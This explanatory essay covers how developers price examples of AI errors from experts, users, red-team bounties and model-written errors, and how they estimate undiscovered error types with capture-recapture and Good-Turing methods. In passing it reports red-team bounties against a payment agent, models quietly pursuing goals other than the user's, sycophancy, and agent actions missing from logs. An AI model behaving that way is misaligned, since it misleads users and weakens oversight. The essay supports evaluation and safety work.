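Experts' pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's analysis of advertisements, reports that on December 4, 2026, median hourly rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 for civil rights attorneys. At that rate, spending 167 hours to find one error would cost about $67,000. The job board's *Geophysics Expert* advertisement offers $80 to $90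 an hour for testing models on mineral exploration data, and its *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert* advertisement also lists a general job evaluating prompts and responses at $40 to $70. Developers probably pay more than these rates, since the platforms that recruit the workers need a margin.

With a bounty, the developer pays only for successful attacks. The contest in *APort Vault* (2026) offered $500, $1,000 and $5,000 for defeating three increasingly difficult versions of a payment agent, and nobody claimed the top prize. Attackers aren't paid for the time they spend on failed attempts, so they may give up on errors that take too long to find.

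Text from a model costs far less. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) compare two models priced at $5,940 and $119 per billion tokens, though the cheaper one is their own company's. At the higher price, using 5,000 tokens to write and check a wrong answer costs about 3 cents. If the check rejects 30% of the answers, roughly the share in Rao and colleagues' data, each usable answer costs about 4 cents.

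The table below uses these prices and some invented assumptions. An expert earns $60 an hour and needs 50 minutes to review an ordinary answer, 10 to check a suspected error and 60 to insert an error. Users report 2% of errors and complain about 0.1% of good answers. The model uses 10,000 tokens on a task that a program can check, charged at the higher of the two prices.

| Source | Cost when half of answers contain an error | Cost when 1 in 200 does |
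|---|---|---|
| Experts review ordinary answers | $100 | $10,000 |
| Experts check user reports | $10.50 | $110 |
| A program checks the model's own answers | $0.12 | $12 |
| Experts insert errors | $60 | $60 |
| A model writes errors, an expert checks them | $14 | $14 |
| A model writes and checks errors | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| A rule damages good answers | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Crowdworkers attack the model, before review | $4.30 to $5.40 (at 35% success) | $47 to $60 (at 3.2% success) |

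Usable examples from user reports become more expensive as the model improves because unjustified complaints continue. Under these assumptions, the share of reports that describe a real error falls from 95% to 9%. Errors that experts find and errors on tasks that a program can check both become 100 times as expensive, but the program-checked errors are very cheap at first.

The cheapest examples contain only errors that somebody planned or that a program can recognize. Buying more of them lowers the average cost per example but may not add any new types of error.

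### Using overlap to estimate what two sources missed

Developers can estimate how many types of error they don't know about from the overlap between two sources. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs in a pond. Biologists catch some frogs, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) discusses a version by the mathematician George Pólya, in which two proofreaders check the same text.

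Suppose red teaming finds n₁ types of error, users find n₂, and m types appear in both lists. If the two sources find errors independently, the red team should have found the same share of the users' types as of all N types:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 60 error types from red teaming, 40 from users and 12 in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The developer knows 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 of them, which leaves 112 to find. Geer recommends a correction for small samples that lowers the estimate to 191.

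Now suppose that 100 of the 200 types are easy to see, and that both sources find only these. Red teaming finds 60% of them and users find 40%. If the two sources find types independently, the expected overlap is 24 types, and the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The developer knows of 76 types and concludes that 24 remain, but the true number is 124, because the formula has estimated only the number of easy-to-see types.

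This is a realistic danger because users and red teamers may overlook the same plausible mistakes. Potts and Sudhof describe a common failure in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't notice. A red teamer looking for harmful replies would also have little reason to record it.

The estimate can also be too high. Red teamers may concentrate on dangerous requests while users mostly encounter ordinary mistakes, which makes the overlap small even if few types of error remain unfound. False alarms also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct, the formula gives the true total divided by the precision of the other list. For example, if 10 of the 50 items on the other list are false, a true total of 100 becomes an estimate of 125.

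The estimate also depends on how broadly the developer defines each type of error. If "wrong date" and "wrong year" are separate types, two reports of the same problem may not match, and the estimate rises. If every false statement belongs to one type, the lists overlap almost completely and the estimate falls.

### What software inspections showed

Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, trace the use of capture-recapture in software inspection to 1992. Each inspector reads the same document and lists its faults, and the overlap between the lists indicates whether another inspection is worthwhile. They found that most software engineering research on the method evaluated it, and they called for more experience using it in practice.

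Developers have reason to be careful with capture-recapture estimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates. They attributed these to unmet assumptions and proposed a correction based on past experience.

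*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) tested several formulas for estimating the total number of faults in requirements documents for NASA software. Later development had revealed the documents' faults, so the researchers could compare each estimate with a known total. The basic formula gave no estimate for 29% of the 66 pairs of inspectors, and its estimates for the other pairs never exceeded the true number. A more flexible formula, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others, once gave an estimate about four times the true number.

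Geer repeats earlier advice to group faults that are about equally easy to find and make a separate estimate for each group. A developer could separate rude replies from subtle bugs, for example. But the method works only if at least two sources find some of the same errors in each group, and the sources may have no subtle errors in common. Geer also suggests having at least three independent teams test the same software.

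### Capture-recapture for AI failures

Researchers have begun to apply capture-recapture to AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study that estimated how complete a security audit by language models was. Another study used models as judges to count label errors, but its ranges were too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

Theodoro's experiments estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from its logs. The logs pass through separate programs, which Theodoro shut down together and restarted during each run. When the estimate used only two of these logs, its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 usable runs. The estimate was about 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, because both logs had lost records in the same outages and so agreed too often. When Theodoro added a record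 of the environment's final state, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

This experiment counted actions, but its lesson about dependence also applies to counting types of error. A developer should compare sources that find errors in different ways. For example, experts who review a random sample of answers don't depend on a user noticing a problem or an attacker thinking of it.

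Running one model several times is a poor substitute for using separate sources. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* had 50 models look for 50 known security flaws ten times each. A model might find one of these flaws in one run and miss it in the next, but the results still varied more than a simple statistical model of independent tries would predict. If some flaws are consistently easier for a model, two runs will find too many of the same flaws, and the estimate of how many remain unfound will be too low.

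Different models can also make the same errors. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems looked for debt conditions in company filings. If people had reviewed only the filings on which the systems disagreed, they would have accepted about 89% of all the filings unread. The paper notes that no calculation based on the outputs can reveal an error that every system makes, and it recommends reviewing a random sample that includes unanimous answers.

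### The chance that the next error is new

A developer can also learn something from a single source. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that appear exactly once:

chance that the next error is a new type ≈ number of types seen once / number of labeled errors

If 45 of 500 labeled errors are the only example of their type, the chance that the next labeled error will be of a new type is about 45 / 500, or 9%. This is because an error picked at random from the 500 has a 9% chance of being of a type that doesn't appear among the other 499.

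*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a worst-case limit on the estimate's error. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 23 percentage points of the true value for 500 examples, and within about 2 points for 50,000. It is usually closer than these limits.

A 9% chance could come from a few fairly common unseen types or from hundreds of rare ones, so it doesn't mean that 9% of all types are missing. The estimate applies only to errors that reach the collection through the same source. If users never report subtle code bugs, those bugs don't affect the estimate, however common they are.

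*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same reasoning to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to expose faults. Böhme treats each kind of program behavior as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. In tests on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of running time, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. They cover only behavior the fuzzer can reach, just as an estimate from user reports covers only what users notice.

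Finding every detailed type of AI failure takes more examples than finding every broad category. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 failures contained every broad category but, on average, only 80.8% of the detailed types. The average rose to 95.4% with 500 failures and 99.2% with 2,000. Sycophancy was among the slowest types to appear. These percentages count only types that occurred in the 3,211 runs, so they don't measure how many other types exist.

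The estimate assumes the system stays the same, which is rarely true for long. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) tracked an AI agent in everyday use and recorded failures whose warning signs never reached a person in a usable form. New forms of these failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, even as the developers added defenses. A developer should therefore recalculate the estimate after each change to the model.

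One example of a type may also be too few to train on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing method to include situations that appear in a dataset too rarely for reliable performance. A developer could set a minimum of, say, ten examples per type and estimate what share of future errors belongs to types below that minimum.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Böhme criticizes a large fuzzing service for giving every project about the same amount of time, although some stop producing anything new within hours. Developers can avoid this mistake by combining the Good-Turing estimate with the price of an example:

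cost per new type = cost per usable example / chance that the next error is a new type

For instance, if user reports cost $110 per usable example and 9% of the next examples would show a new type of error, each new type costs about $1,200 to find. If automatically checked failures cost $12 per usable example but only 1% would show a new type, each new type also costs about $1,200. The developer can recalculate the cost per new type for each source after each batch and move money to the cheaper source, giving more weight to error types that could do serious harm.

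This formula doesn't work for constructed errors, because the builder decides which types to include. But construction can cheaply supply more examples of a type the developer already knows. A sensible order is to find new types in natural sources, then use rules, models or experts to produce more examples of the rare ones.

The developer should first set aside some natural errors for testing. These should come from a random sample of ordinary answers, because a test made from user reports would miss the same errors as training data from user reports. The table shows one way to spend $100,000 on a model that makes an error in 10% of its answers. It uses the earlier assumptions and a price of $75 for each successful attack after review.

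| Purchase | Spending | Usable errors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review 1,000 random answers | $50,000 | 100 | Testing only |
| Experts check 1,500 user reports | $15,000 | About 1,030 | Training |
| Crowdworkers attack the model | $15,000 | 200 | Training |
| Experts insert errors of rare types | $20,000 | About 330 | Training |

Half of the money goes to only 100 errors, but without them the developer can't tell whether the other purchases helped. The natural errors from users also matter for training. A few hundred real bugs greatly improved the precision of a bug detector that He and colleagues had first trained on artificial ones. Once the developer knows the main types of error, thousands of model-written examples would add little to the total cost.

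A test with 100 errors measures a detector's recall to within about 10 percentage points, but it may contain no errors of some rare types. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, a test with 100 natural errors has a 63% chance of including a type that makes up 1% of such errors, and a test needs 299 to raise that chance to 95%. At $500 each, 299 errors would cost about $150,000, more than the whole budget.

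The random sample also provides a check on the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose 25 of its 100 errors belong to types absent from the training data. Then about a quarter of the errors that experts can recognize in ordinary use belong to types the developer had missed, even if the findings of users and red teamers largely overlapped. The developer will want to collect more examples of those types for training. After that, the same 100 errors can no longer show how well the model or detector handles types nobody had thought of, so the next test needs a new random sample.
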